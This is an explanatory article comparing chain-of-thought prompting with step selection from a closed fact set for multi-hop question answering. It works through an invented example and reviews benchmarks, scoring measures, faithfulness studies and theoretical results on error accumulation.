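# Chain-of-thought prompting versus selecting each reasoning step from a fixed set of facts: which gives more reliable multi-hop inference

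## The two ways of reasoning in several steps, worked on one question

Multi-hop inference reaches a conclusion by combining two or more facts in sequence. Each link in the sequence is a hop. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) gives the example of a person who wants to know the national bird of the country with a negative carbon footprint. That person has to identify the country (Bhutan) before looking up the bird (the raven).

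Language models, which are programs trained to continue a text, can do this kind of reasoning by writing intermediate steps and then an answer, with no restriction on what a step may contain. This method is called chain of thought. A more constrained method, step selection, starts from a closed list of statements called the fact set, then scores those statements and chooses one or more at each step. Both methods produce an answer and a trace, which is the sequence of reasoning steps. A freely written trace can contain whatever the question needs, but also false statements, while a selected trace contains only supplied statements, though they may be the wrong ones.

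### What counts as a hop

Mavi and colleagues define the task in terms of a question *q* and a set of contexts *C*, where a context is any independent piece of information, such as a sentence or a document. An answer *a* is correct if some subset of *C* with at least two members entails that *a* answers *q*. If *C* has no such subset, the correct output is that the question is unanswerable. A reasoning chain is an ordering of that subset in which each context leads to the next and the last one leads to *a*. In the survey's closed setting, each question comes with its own small set of contexts, which is enough to answer it but may include irrelevant material. In the open setting, the contexts are an entire corpus. A preliminary search can turn an open problem into a closed one, but the contexts are then sufficient only if the search finds the ones needed.

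Not all researchers count hops the same way. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), a study of reasoning models' errors, counts one hop per distinct document, however much the model extracts from it. The same question can therefore have three hops in one paper and two in another.

An invented question shows how both procedures work: "In which country was the director of the film Grey Harbour born?" The fact set has four statements.

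- F1: Rosa Lind directed the film Grey Harbour.
- F2: Rosa Lind was born in Tarn.
- F3: Tarn is a town in Norland.
- F4: The film Grey Harbour is set in Sudland.

The answer is Norland, and it needs F1, F2 and F3. F4 is a distractor, a statement that looks relevant but plays no part in the answer. (Strictly, one must also know that Norland is a country. Mavi and colleagues leave commonsense knowledge of this kind out of their definition for simplicity, while noting that it could count as a further hop.)

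### Chain of thought

In the original version, described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models worked examples, each with a question, a chain of thought and an answer. The model then answered a new question in the same pattern. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight examples by hand. For Grey Harbour, the prompt would hold a few solved questions on other subjects, then F1 to F4 and the question. A good continuation would be "Rosa Lind directed Grey Harbour. She was born in Tarn. Tarn is a town in Norland. The answer is Norland."

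When Wei and colleagues had the model give its answer before its reasoning, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, which gives the model extra computation but no content, did not help either. At least in 2022, gains appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains.

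Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the worked examples. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning. The second prompt repeats all of this text and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of that period, accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems called MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Using eight worked examples raised it further, to 93.0%. The gain did not carry over to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require implicit multi-hop reasoning, where the best result was 54.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 54.3% without it. Multi-step arithmetic and multi-hop factual questions are evidently different problems, and much of the early enthusiasm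 for chain of thought came from results on arithmetic.

Today's reasoning models need neither device, because their training already makes them write long reasoning before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model R1-Zero wrote many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning made the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed the required format, with the reasoning between designated tags. It did not depend on whether the steps were sound. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to re-check its earlier steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes this method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

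OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide likewise describes reasoning models as generating an internal chain of thought. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI tells users of its o-series reasoning models to leave out the phrase "think step by step" because the models are already trained to reason this way.

In all of these versions, the model generates text one token at a time, based on the prompt, the text so far and what it learned in training. The same process produces sentences copied from the fact set and sentences with no source, and the two kinds look alike on the page.

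### Step selection

Step selection is a loop:

1. Form a query from the question and the steps so far.
2. Score every remaining statement in the fact set against the query.
3. Take the statement with the highest score, or several of them.
4. Optionally, infer a new statement from those chosen and add it to the fact set.
5. Decide whether to stop. If not, return to 1.

Implementations differ mostly in the query, the scorer and the optional inference. *Hybrid Autoregressive Inference for Scalable Multi-hop Explanation Regeneration* (Valentino, Thayaparan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that gathers the facts that explain a scientific statement. The query is the statement followed by all the facts chosen so far. The system infers nothing new and stops after a set number of steps.

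Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, used the full loop, with a separately trained language model for each job. The selection model outputs labels such as "sent 3", and the program substitutes the corresponding sentences, so the model cannot introduce a made-up fact at this step. An inference model then draws a conclusion from the selected sentences without access to the question, which keeps it from jumping straight to an answer. After each step, a third model, the halter, checks whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If the system reaches its step limit first, it outputs "Unknown". The system can also keep several partial reasoning traces and continue those that a further model rates highest, which gives it some protection against one bad early choice.

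### Four ways to score a fact

Much of the difference between one step-selection system and another lies in the scorer. Two common scorers represent the query and the fact as vectors, that is, lists of numbers, and compare them by cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **f**) = (**q** · **f**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**f**‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

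**Word overlap.** In the simplest case, the vector has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if not. The cosine is then the number of shared words divided by √(*m* × *n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of distinct words in each text. BM25, a standard formula in search engines, also scores shared words but gives rare ones more weight.

A **bi-encoder** is a neural network that converts each text separately into an embedding, a list of numbers built so that related texts get similar lists. It can therefore match texts that have no words in common. It is also fast, because a program can embed the fact set once and reuse the results. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a network that had to process every pair, and about 5 seconds with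 embeddings. A more recent bi-encoder, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is trained to raise the cosine similarity between a query and a relevant document and lower it for irrelevant ones.

A **cross-encoder** takes in the query and the fact together and outputs one score, so it can relate individual words in one text to words in the other. Reimers and Gurevych compared it with the bi-encoder on arguments about topics such as gun control, where two arguments counted as similar only if they shared both claims and reasons. The two designs scored nearly the same on familiar topics, but on a topic absent from training, the bi-encoder's rank correlation was about 7 points lower. However, *Poly-encoders* (2019) measured cross-encoders at roughly a hundred times slower than bi-encoders, and step selection repeats the slow scoring at every step because the query changes.

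A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and this can serve as a score. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) scores each supplied fact by its probability as the next piece of the reasoning, because a model left to write its own selections often made up facts. *Few-shot Reranking for Multi-hop QA via Language Model Prompting* (2022) presents PromptRank, which scores a sequence of documents by how probable the question is given those documents. With T5-Large, scoring the sequence as a whole gave a recall of 46.9% in the top two places, against 22.8% for scoring each document separately.

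The categories overlap a little. Zhang and colleagues' reranking model takes the query and document together as input, as a cross-encoder does, but its score is based on how likely the next word is to be "yes" rather than "no".

Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering*, ran examples of all four on the same candidate passages from three multi-hop question sets. The table gives the percentage of the two top-ranked passages that were needed.

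| Scorer | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 52 | 34 | 50 |
| Bi-encoder (Contriever) | 47 | 32 | 27 |
| Query and passage together (MonoT5) | 41 | 52 | 62 |
| Likelihood (PromptRank) | 51 | 42 | 48 |

No scorer leads on all three, and plain word overlap beats the embeddings every time. Contriever dates from 2021 and was trained without labelled examples, so a current embedding model might well do better. But Jain and Garimella point to a problem that a better similarity measure would not fix. All the scorers in the table were built to judge relevance, and a relevant passage is not always useful, since it may become useful only once another passage has supplied a name or a link. They instead trained a small model on usefulness ratings, which GPT-4o assigned based on how another model, o1, used each passage in its written reasoning. That scorer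 reached 88%, 62% and 95%.

### Grey Harbour by both methods

The same difficulty appears in the invented example, even with a crude scorer that takes the cosine between sets of content words and counts "director" and "directed" as one word. The question has six content words (country, director, film, Grey, Harbour, born), and so does F1. They share four, so F1 scores 4/√36, or 0.667. Under Valentino and colleagues' rule, the query keeps the question and adds each chosen fact.

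| Query | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.667 | 0.204 | 0 | 0.548 | F1 |
| Question + F1 | chosen | 0.530 | 0 | 0.474 | F2 |
| Question + F1 + F2 | chosen | chosen | 0.192 | 0.447 | F4 |

The first two choices are right. At the third step, the procedure selects F4 because it shares "film", "Grey" and "Harbour" with the query, although those words are no longer needed. F3, which would settle the question, shares only "Tarn". The procedure ends with F1, F2 and F4, and answers Sudland because it is the only possible country in those facts.

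Using only the latest fact as the query fixes the third step but breaks the second. At the third step, F3 scores 0.289 against F2 alone, and F4 scores zero. At the second step, however, F4 scores 0.548 against F1 alone and F2 only 0.408, so the procedure selects F4, the fact about where the film is set. This is a small case of semantic drift, the tendency of a growing chain of facts to move away from the question. A better query for the third step would be "In which country is Tarn?", against which F3 scores 0.408 and F4 scores zero. But writing that query requires understanding which part of the question is still open, and cosine similarity does not provide that understanding.

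*BMGQ* (2025), which presents a method for generating multi-hop questions, reports a comparable problem with real embeddings. Choosing each new link by cosine similarity produced groups of thematically related entities but no multi-hop paths. The paper replaced similarity with an entailment test, which checks whether a passage supports a stated relation between two entities.

Chain of thought can fail on Grey Harbour as well, and the result is much easier to read: "Rosa Lind directed Grey Harbour. She was born in Tarn. Tarn is in Sudland. So the director was born in Sudland." The third sentence is a made-up fact, neither supplied nor inferred from the supplied facts, and nothing in the prose shows that anything is wrong. It may come from the nearby mention of Sudland in F4 or from the training data.

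### Connected traces, valid traces and reliability

The two failures end in the same wrong answer, but they are different errors, which Creswell and Shanahan's definitions help distinguish. They define a reasoning step as a set of selected statements paired with a statement inferred from them. A trace is connected if every selected statement is either in the fact set or was inferred at an earlier step. It is valid if it is connected and every inference follows logically from its premises.

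Suppose the step-selection procedure concludes from F1, F2 and F4 that the director was born in Sudland. Its trace is connected because all three premises are in the fact set. But it is not valid, because where a film is set has no bearing on where its director was born. The chain of thought is valid, since its conclusion would follow if Tarn were in Sudland, but it is not connected because the fact set does not place Tarn there.

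A program can check connection when a trace cites its premises by label. Validity is harder to check because someone or something has to judge each inference. Selecting from a closed list therefore ensures connection but not validity. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that their guarantee of valid traces assumes the inference model reasons correctly. A valid inference can also fail to answer the question. For example, F1 and F2 together imply that the director was born in Tarn, which is true but does not name a country.

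"Reliable" can mean, among other things, that the answer is right or that the steps are sound, which for a closed fact set means a valid trace. The two often go together, but not always. Wei and colleagues inspected 50 correct answers to arithmetic problems by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found two that rested on faulty reasoning. Among 50 wrong answers, 46% had chains that were correct apart from a minor slip. A method can therefore look better or worse when judged by its answers than when judged by its steps.

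The remaining meaning is that the answer depends on the steps. A model may settle on "Norland" first and then write a valid trace that had no influence on the answer. Researchers use the term faithfulness for whether the stated reasoning produced the answer. Step selection does not guarantee faithfulness, because a language model given the question along with the selected facts F1, F2 and F3 can still answer from memory. Creswell and Shanahan guard against this by having the halter produce the answer from the final inference. The halter is given little else, apart from the list of choices when the question is multiple-choice.

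With free chain of thought, finding out how much the final answer depends on a written step takes measurement. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability of a given final answer. They estimate that probability by cutting the reasoning off before and after the step and letting the model finish repeatedly from each point, usually 50 times. In one solution to a geometry problem, two sentences both announced a check for a possible error. One left the probability of the final answer unchanged, while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Nothing in the wording showed which sentence mattered, and language models acting as judges were poor at identifying the important steps.

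These experiments used mathematics problems and mostly small open models (Qwen3, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters), so the results do not carry over directly to multi-hop questions about facts. The measure is also limited because the model writes new reasoning each time it finishes from a cut-off point. A step may show no measured importance only because the model would have replaced it with another just as good, and the answer could still depend on writing out some reasoning.

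## The test sets and the measures of success

Most experiments on chain of thought and step selection use one or more of seven test sets. Some sets supply every fact needed for the answer and others do not, and the amount of irrelevant text ranges from none to all of Wikipedia. A method's score depends heavily on these conditions, and just as much on the choice of measure.

### Invented worlds: bAbI and ProofWriter

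*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presents the 20 bAbI tasks, which are built from a simulation in which characters walk between places and pick up objects. A program turns the events into a short story and generates questions about it. For example, to answer "Where is the football?", a reader has to combine "John is in the playground" with "John picked up the football". The dataset also lists the sentences that support each answer.

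Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) report in *Dyna-bAbI* that stories average 15.5 sentences in the two-fact task and 51.9 in the three-fact task, so about 94% of the sentences in the three-fact task are distractors. By 2021, models had solved the original tasks with over 99% accuracy, but even pretrained models lost 30–50% in accuracy on questions that combined skills from separate training tasks.

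The story always contains the supporting facts but leaves out most of the rules for using them. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, point out that a model has to learn from examples that somebody who goes to the hallway is then in the hallway. Their own dataset, RuleTaker, states the rules in plain English alongside the facts. Each question concerns an invented world with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. One world has ten facts and four rules, and proving that Bob is green requires one fact (Bob is big) and two rules (big people are rough, and rough people are green). The other eleven statements are distractors.

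*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) extends RuleTaker into five sets of about 100,000 questions each, the hardest of which need up to five steps. The data include every proof of each provable statement, and some statements have more than 3,000. In one version of the data, any statement without a proof counts as false. In the other, the open-world version, the correct response to a statement with neither a proof nor a disproof is "Unknown". The needed facts are therefore always present when a proof exists, and deliberately left out for the "Unknown" questions.

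### Science facts: WorldTree and EntailmentBank

*WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) provides explanations for 1,680 elementary-school science questions. Each sentence in an explanation, such as "water is a kind of liquid", is a row from a shared collection of 4,950, so the collection contains the facts each question needs, along with thousands of others. The explanations average 6.3 rows. The corpus leaves out about a fifth of the original questions because they needed spatial, mathematical or other specialised knowledge that did not fit this format.

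Each sentence in a WorldTree explanation must also share words with the question, the answer or another sentence in the explanation. That rule probably favors scorers that count shared words.

WorldTree lists the facts that belong to an explanation but doesn't show how they combine. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, which adds this information for 1,840 science questions. Annotators arranged the facts in a tree in which each conclusion follows from the statements directly below it. The average tree has 3.2 inferences. The test has three versions. Task 1 supplies only the gold facts, the ones in the annotators' tree. Task 2 adds 15 to 20 distractors according to the task definition, although the results section describes adding enough to reach 30 sentences in total. Task 3 supplies the whole corpus, which lacks some facts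 specific to a question, such as that a ball is rolling down a hill.

In the original test, the system receives the correct answer and only has to build the tree. Creswell and Shanahan supplied the multiple-choice options instead, so the system also has to find the answer. Results on the two versions are not comparable.

### Wikipedia passages: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue

HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, each designed to need information from two Wikipedia articles. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a distractor setting in which each question comes with two gold paragraphs and eight that a word-matching search program retrieved. Unlike WorldTree's design rule, this setting probably works against scorers based on word overlap, because the distractors were chosen for the words they contain. In the full-wiki setting, the system has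 to search Wikipedia for the paragraphs.

Some HotpotQA questions do not need two hops. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) cites several studies that found patterns in the data that let a model answer without combining information. 2WikiMultiHopQA was partly a response to such problems. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes generating its questions by applying logical rules to a structured database, so that they would require several hops. *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable* (2021) counts 192,606 of these questions and notes that the test also scores the path through the evidence. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) gives the numbers of supplied and needed paragraphs in the table below. MuSiQue instead joins single-hop questions into questions of two to four hops, according to *STEPER*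 (2025).

| Test set | Supplied with each question | Needed for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI, two-fact task | 15.5 sentences on average | 2 |
| bAbI, three-fact task | 51.9 sentences on average | 3 |
| ProofWriter | 1–16 facts and 1–9 rules | Enough for 0–5 steps |
| WorldTree | 4,950 facts | 6.3 on average |
| EntailmentBank, Task 2 | Up to 30 sentences | About 4 |
| HotpotQA, distractor setting | 10 paragraphs | 2 |
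| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10 paragraphs | 2–4 |
| MuSiQue | Needed and irrelevant passages | Enough for 2–4 hops |

The three Wikipedia sets don't always include the facts needed to answer their questions, though they are meant to. For *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) drew 1,300 questions from the sets' distractor versions and had two people check whether the supplied evidence established the reference answer and no other. Of these, 866 (67%) passed. Some wrong answers on unscreened data therefore result from flawed questions.

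### Scoring the answer

Exact match is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 if not. The F1 score, which has nothing to do with the fact labelled F1 in the Grey Harbour example, gives partial credit for shared words:

precision = shared words / words in the answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Norland" and a system answers "Tarn, Norland", exact match is 0, precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and the F1 score is 0.667. The test's overall result is the average over all questions.

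For systems that can decline to answer, accuracy after abstentions is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions answered. A system that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 54 right scores 90% on this measure and 54% on ordinary accuracy, so the figure means little without the share of questions answered. Creswell and Shanahan's system scored 87.5% on EntailmentBank's Task 1 and 83.7% on Task 2 when they excluded the questions for which it output "Unknown". "Unknown" is an abstention here, but it can be the correct answer in the open-world version of ProofWriter.

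### Scoring the facts and the steps

Let *G* be the set of gold facts and *S* the set of facts a method used. Vertical bars give the number of facts in a set.

precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*|

recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

Jaccard similarity = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S* ∪ *G*|

Jaccard similarity is the number of facts the two sets share divided by the number of facts that appear in either. It can also compare whole steps, which match only if both their premises and their conclusions agree. Creswell and Shanahan report it for facts, conclusions and steps, ignoring order in each case.

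Two further measures apply to a ranked list. Average precision finds the position *k* of each gold fact, takes the precision of the list down to that position, and averages the results:

AP = (1/|*G*|) × Σ precision at *k*, summed over the positions of the gold facts

Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all questions. Mean reciprocal rank is the mean of 1/*r*, where *r* is the position of the first gold fact. It ignores all later gold facts, so it is a poor measure for multi-hop inference, which needs all of them.

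The share of problems with a made-up fact is the fraction of all problems whose trace contains at least one such fact. A made-up fact counts even if it happens to be true.

### Grey Harbour scored

In the Grey Harbour example, step selection chose F1, F2 and F4, answered Sudland and left F3 for last. The correct answer was Norland, which follows from F1, F2 and F3. A chain of thought might read: "Rosa Lind directed Grey Harbour. She was born in Vell, the capital of Norland. So the director was born in Norland." The answer is right, but the second sentence is made up and contradicts F2, which gives her birthplace as Tarn.

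| Measure | Step selection (Sudland) | Chain of thought (Norland) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 1 |
| F1 score of the answer | 0 | 1 |
| Precision of gold facts | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Recall of gold facts | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| Jaccard similarity of facts | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Average precision | (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.917 | No ranking |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | No ranking |
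| Contains a made-up fact | No | Yes |

The trace with the wrong answer scores better on every measure of the facts. Its average precision of 0.917 looks especially good partly because the fact set is so small. With three gold facts out of four, even the worst possible order scores 0.639. Average precision also doesn't depend on when the reasoning stopped, so F3 adds 3/4 to the sum although the procedure never used it. Unused facts can also raise the score on WorldTree, where Valentino and colleagues ran a fixed number of selection steps, ranked all the remaining facts and computed MAP on the full list.

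Overlap with gold facts suits step selection because the selected facts and the gold facts come from the same list and can be scored by comparing labels. A chain of thought is free text, so someone must match its sentences to the list before any of these measures apply. The made-up-fact measure also favours selection, since a procedure that can only copy from the list has almost no way to introduce a made-up fact.

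Answer accuracy has the opposite weakness. A chain of thought can reach the right answer by a lucky guess or from memory and still score full marks on exact match. For this reason, some experiments withhold the evidence and check whether the model still answers correctly.

ProofWriter shows how far proof accuracy can fall below answer accuracy. Tafjord and colleagues trained the language model T5-11B on problems of up to three steps to write the answer and the whole proof in one go. On open-world problems that needed five steps, 93.7% of its answers were correct but only 35.1% of its proofs were. The proof score is fair here because the data list every possible proof and the model had to match only one.

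The two kinds of measure can also rank systems differently. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) compared several systems on HotpotQA. One had an F1 score of 63.8 for answers and 79.3 for supporting facts. Another scored lower on answers (60.0) and slightly higher on supporting facts (80.1).

### Good explanations that differ from the gold ones

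Outside invented worlds, nobody can list every good explanation, and most test sets record just one per question. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, measured how many relevant facts this leaves out in a later version of WorldTree, with about 4,400 questions and 9,000 facts. Science teachers rated the relevance of about 29 candidate facts per question. They judged 98.5% of the gold facts relevant, but also found about 18 relevant facts per question that were not in the gold explanation, which averages about six facts.

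The study then compared automatic scores with human judgements of whole explanations on 50 questions. Relevance was the percentage of an explanation's facts that bear on the question. In the automatic scoring, an explanation was complete if it contained every gold fact the teachers had rated important. In the human scoring, it was complete if its facts led from the question to the answer without a significant gap.

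| System | Relevance, automatic | Relevance, human | Complete, automatic | Complete, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes facts (T5) | 53 | 82 | 10 | 44 |
| Ranks facts (BERT) | 72 | 93 | 36 | 72 |
| Fills in patterns of related facts | 74 | 79 | 21 | 44 |

Automatic scoring missed at least half of the complete explanations from every system. One good explanation of why clearing trees leads to soil erosion shared no facts with the gold explanation. In the human scoring, the system that wrote facts and the one that filled in patterns tied at 0.57 on a combination of relevance and completeness. Their automatic scores were 0.17 and 0.33 respectively, which alone would have made the second system look clearly better.

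The human figures also have limits. One of the study's authors judged completeness, although a teacher's judgements matched 89% of theirs. The teachers agreed only moderately on relevance, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of the three systems wrote a chain of thought in today's sense. T5, which came closest, lost the most on relevance in the automatic scoring, which suggests that scoring by overlap with gold facts penalizes free writing the most. But the scoring also helped the system by replacing each sentence T5 wrote with the WorldTree fact that shared the most words with it, so a made-up fact would have counted as the real fact it most resembled.

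Dalvi and colleagues found a similar shortfall on EntailmentBank. In a sample of 50 trees for Task 1, people judged 58% fully correct, while automatic comparison with the gold trees marked about 35% as correct. A common cause was that a system's tree was valid but had a different structure from the gold tree. For example, if the gold tree combines three facts in one step to reach its conclusion, and a system combines two of them first and then adds the third, the system scores 100% on facts and 0% on steps.

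People also agree less on steps than on answers. *HotpotQA* (2018) reports that crowd workers agreed less on supporting facts than on answers, and suggests that the task may be more subjective. When Chu and colleagues had people label language models' reasoning, agreement was almost perfect on whether an answer was correct (0.99 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa) but lower on whether a step had support (0.73). Step-level measures assess what matters most for a valid trace, but their labels are less certain.

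### Scoring written steps without gold facts

Reference-free scoring examines the written steps themselves, without comparing them to a gold explanation. ROSCOE and ReCEval score steps this way, and REVEAL is a dataset for testing such methods. According to Chu and colleagues, together they cover correctness, informativeness, relevance and support from the evidence. In the Grey Harbour example, a check for support should flag the claim that Rosa Lind was born in Vell, since no supplied fact backs it, and a check for correctness should flag the inference from the film's setting to its director's birthplace.

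More recent verifiers, including RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, check whether the evidence supports each claim. Chu and colleagues tested these three on 2,598 chain-of-thought responses that people had already labelled. The responses came from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Chu and colleagues set each verifier's threshold so that it would wrongly flag at most 5% of the reliable responses. RAGAS did best, catching 40.8% of the responses that contained an unsupported step. It caught only 11.0% of the responses in which every step had support but the reasoning addressed the wrong question or did not establish the submitted answer.

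A check for support is not designed to find this second kind of failure, so the study added two other checks. The first compares the question with the trace to see whether the reasoning addresses the question. The second compares the trace with the final answer to see whether the reasoning establishes that answer. Neither uses the evidence. At the same threshold, they caught 42.1% and 42.8% of these failures, about four times as many as RAGAS.

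## What theory predicts about errors in each method

If each step in a trace is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are correct with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.95, that is 0.774 for five steps and 0.599 for ten. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes a well-known version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 applied it to every token a language model writes. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, and *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates that a model with an error rate of 0.1% per move would solve it only about 36% of the time.

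The calculation applies to step selection as much as to chain of thought, because it does not depend on how each step is produced. Selection may even have more places to fail, since each hop in Creswell and Shanahan's system requires choosing facts and then making an inference from them. If each of these succeeds 95% of the time, five hops succeed 59.9% of the time, the same as ten single steps. But splitting the work may make each part easier, which would raise *p*.

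### Correlated, harmless and repaired errors

Real errors are not independent. If a model answers 100 ten-step questions and gets every step right on 95 of them and every step wrong on the other five, each step is right 95% of the time, but so are whole traces, far above the 59.9% predicted under independence. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles* treats *p*ⁿ as an upper limit on the grounds that correlation can only lower success. This is wrong if *p* is the average success rate per step. If *p* is instead the success rate when all earlier steps were right, and it stays constant, *p*ⁿ is exactly the chance of a flawless trace, regardless of what happens after the first error.

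*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model bases all its later text on what it has already written, including its mistakes. This affects its chance of recovering from an error. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) estimates the probability of failure at step *t* as roughly *q*(1 + *c*)ᵗ⁻¹, where *q* is the failure rate after error-free steps and *c* is the influence of earlier errors. With *q* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, the probability of failure at the tenth step is about 12%. These values are only illustrative, and the paper does not fit the formula to data. Step selection has the same weakness when the query includes the facts chosen so far, because one wrong fact then changes every later score.

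The calculation also assumes that every error makes the final answer wrong, but many do not. In the Grey Harbour example, choosing F4 (where the film is set) before F3 (where Tarn is) would add only one step if the procedure could continue and the inference ignored F4. A conclusion may also be reachable by several routes, as with the ProofWriter statements that have thousands of proofs.

If a model notices and fixes half of its errors, a success rate of 0.95 per step becomes 0.975, and ten steps succeed 77.6% of the time instead of 59.9%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence, which is hard to explain if errors only accumulate. Reasoning models such as R1-Zero re-check earlier steps, but a plain selection loop cannot go back and replace a fact it has chosen. Creswell and Shanahan partly make up for this by keeping several incomplete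 traces.

### What written steps make possible

There is also a theoretical argument for chain of thought. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next token, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without chain of thought inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. With enough written steps, transformers can solve problems in classes that complexity theorists believe are much larger.

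The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer. It writes the computer's current state and memory as tokens, reads them back on the next pass, and carries out one more operation. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal analysed how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they showed that a number of steps that grows polynomially with the input gives exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved both impossibility and positive results for problems including arithmetic expressions, linear equations and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored solutions to smaller problems.

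These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained model writes the right intermediate steps on a given question. The constructions also work without error, and it is uncertain whether trained models do.

The theorems also have limited relevance to short multi-hop questions because they concern problems that grow without bound, such as following a chain of any length. Looking up three facts in a row is a fixed amount of work, which one pass through the model could do in principle. The benefit of working in steps comes from feeding results back into the model, which a selection loop also does when it adds each fact or inference to the next query. The theorems therefore support working in steps over answering at once, but provide little evidence on whether the steps should be free text.

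### What selection from a fact set guarantees

The main theoretical argument for step selection is that it always produces a connected trace, even with a poor scorer, because the program can draw premises only from the fact set and earlier inferences. This guarantee fails if the selector is allowed to paraphrase facts, since paraphrasing can change their meaning.

As the Grey Harbour example showed, a connected trace can still use the wrong facts or contain a bad inference. The supplied facts may also be false.

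A better scorer cannot fix an incomplete fact set. If the set lacks a needed fact for 10% of questions, at most 90% can have a valid trace that reaches the answer. Answers from free chain of thought don't have this limit. If Tarn were a real town and F3 were missing, a model might remember the right country from training, although that would still count as a made-up fact.

### A formal account of semantic drift

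Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, asked how long a chain can get before imprecise language makes it unreliable. They start with a hidden meaning graph of *n* concepts, in which every link is a true relation. A reasoning system sees only a linguistic graph, which differs from it in four ways:

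- Each concept appears as λ different words or phrases.
- A true link survives between two matching phrases only with probability *p*₊.
- A false link appears between phrases for unlinked concepts with probability *p*₋.
- A similarity test fails to match phrases with the same meaning with probability ε₊, and matches phrases with different meanings with probability ε₋.

The system has to decide whether two phrases stand for concepts that a path of *d* links joins, or for concepts with no connection at all. Let η = *p*₋ + ε₋ − *p*₋ε₋, the probability that two unrelated phrases look linked. Khashabi and colleagues prove three results, where *c* is a constant:

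1. If η is below 1/(2*e*λ²*n* × *B*²), where *B* is the largest number of concepts within *d* links of any one concept, a simple search for a short path can work.
2. If η is at least *c*/(λ*n*) and *d* grows at least as fast as log *n*, that simple search fails.
3. If η is above *c* log *n*/(λ*n*) and *d* is above log *n*, every method fails.

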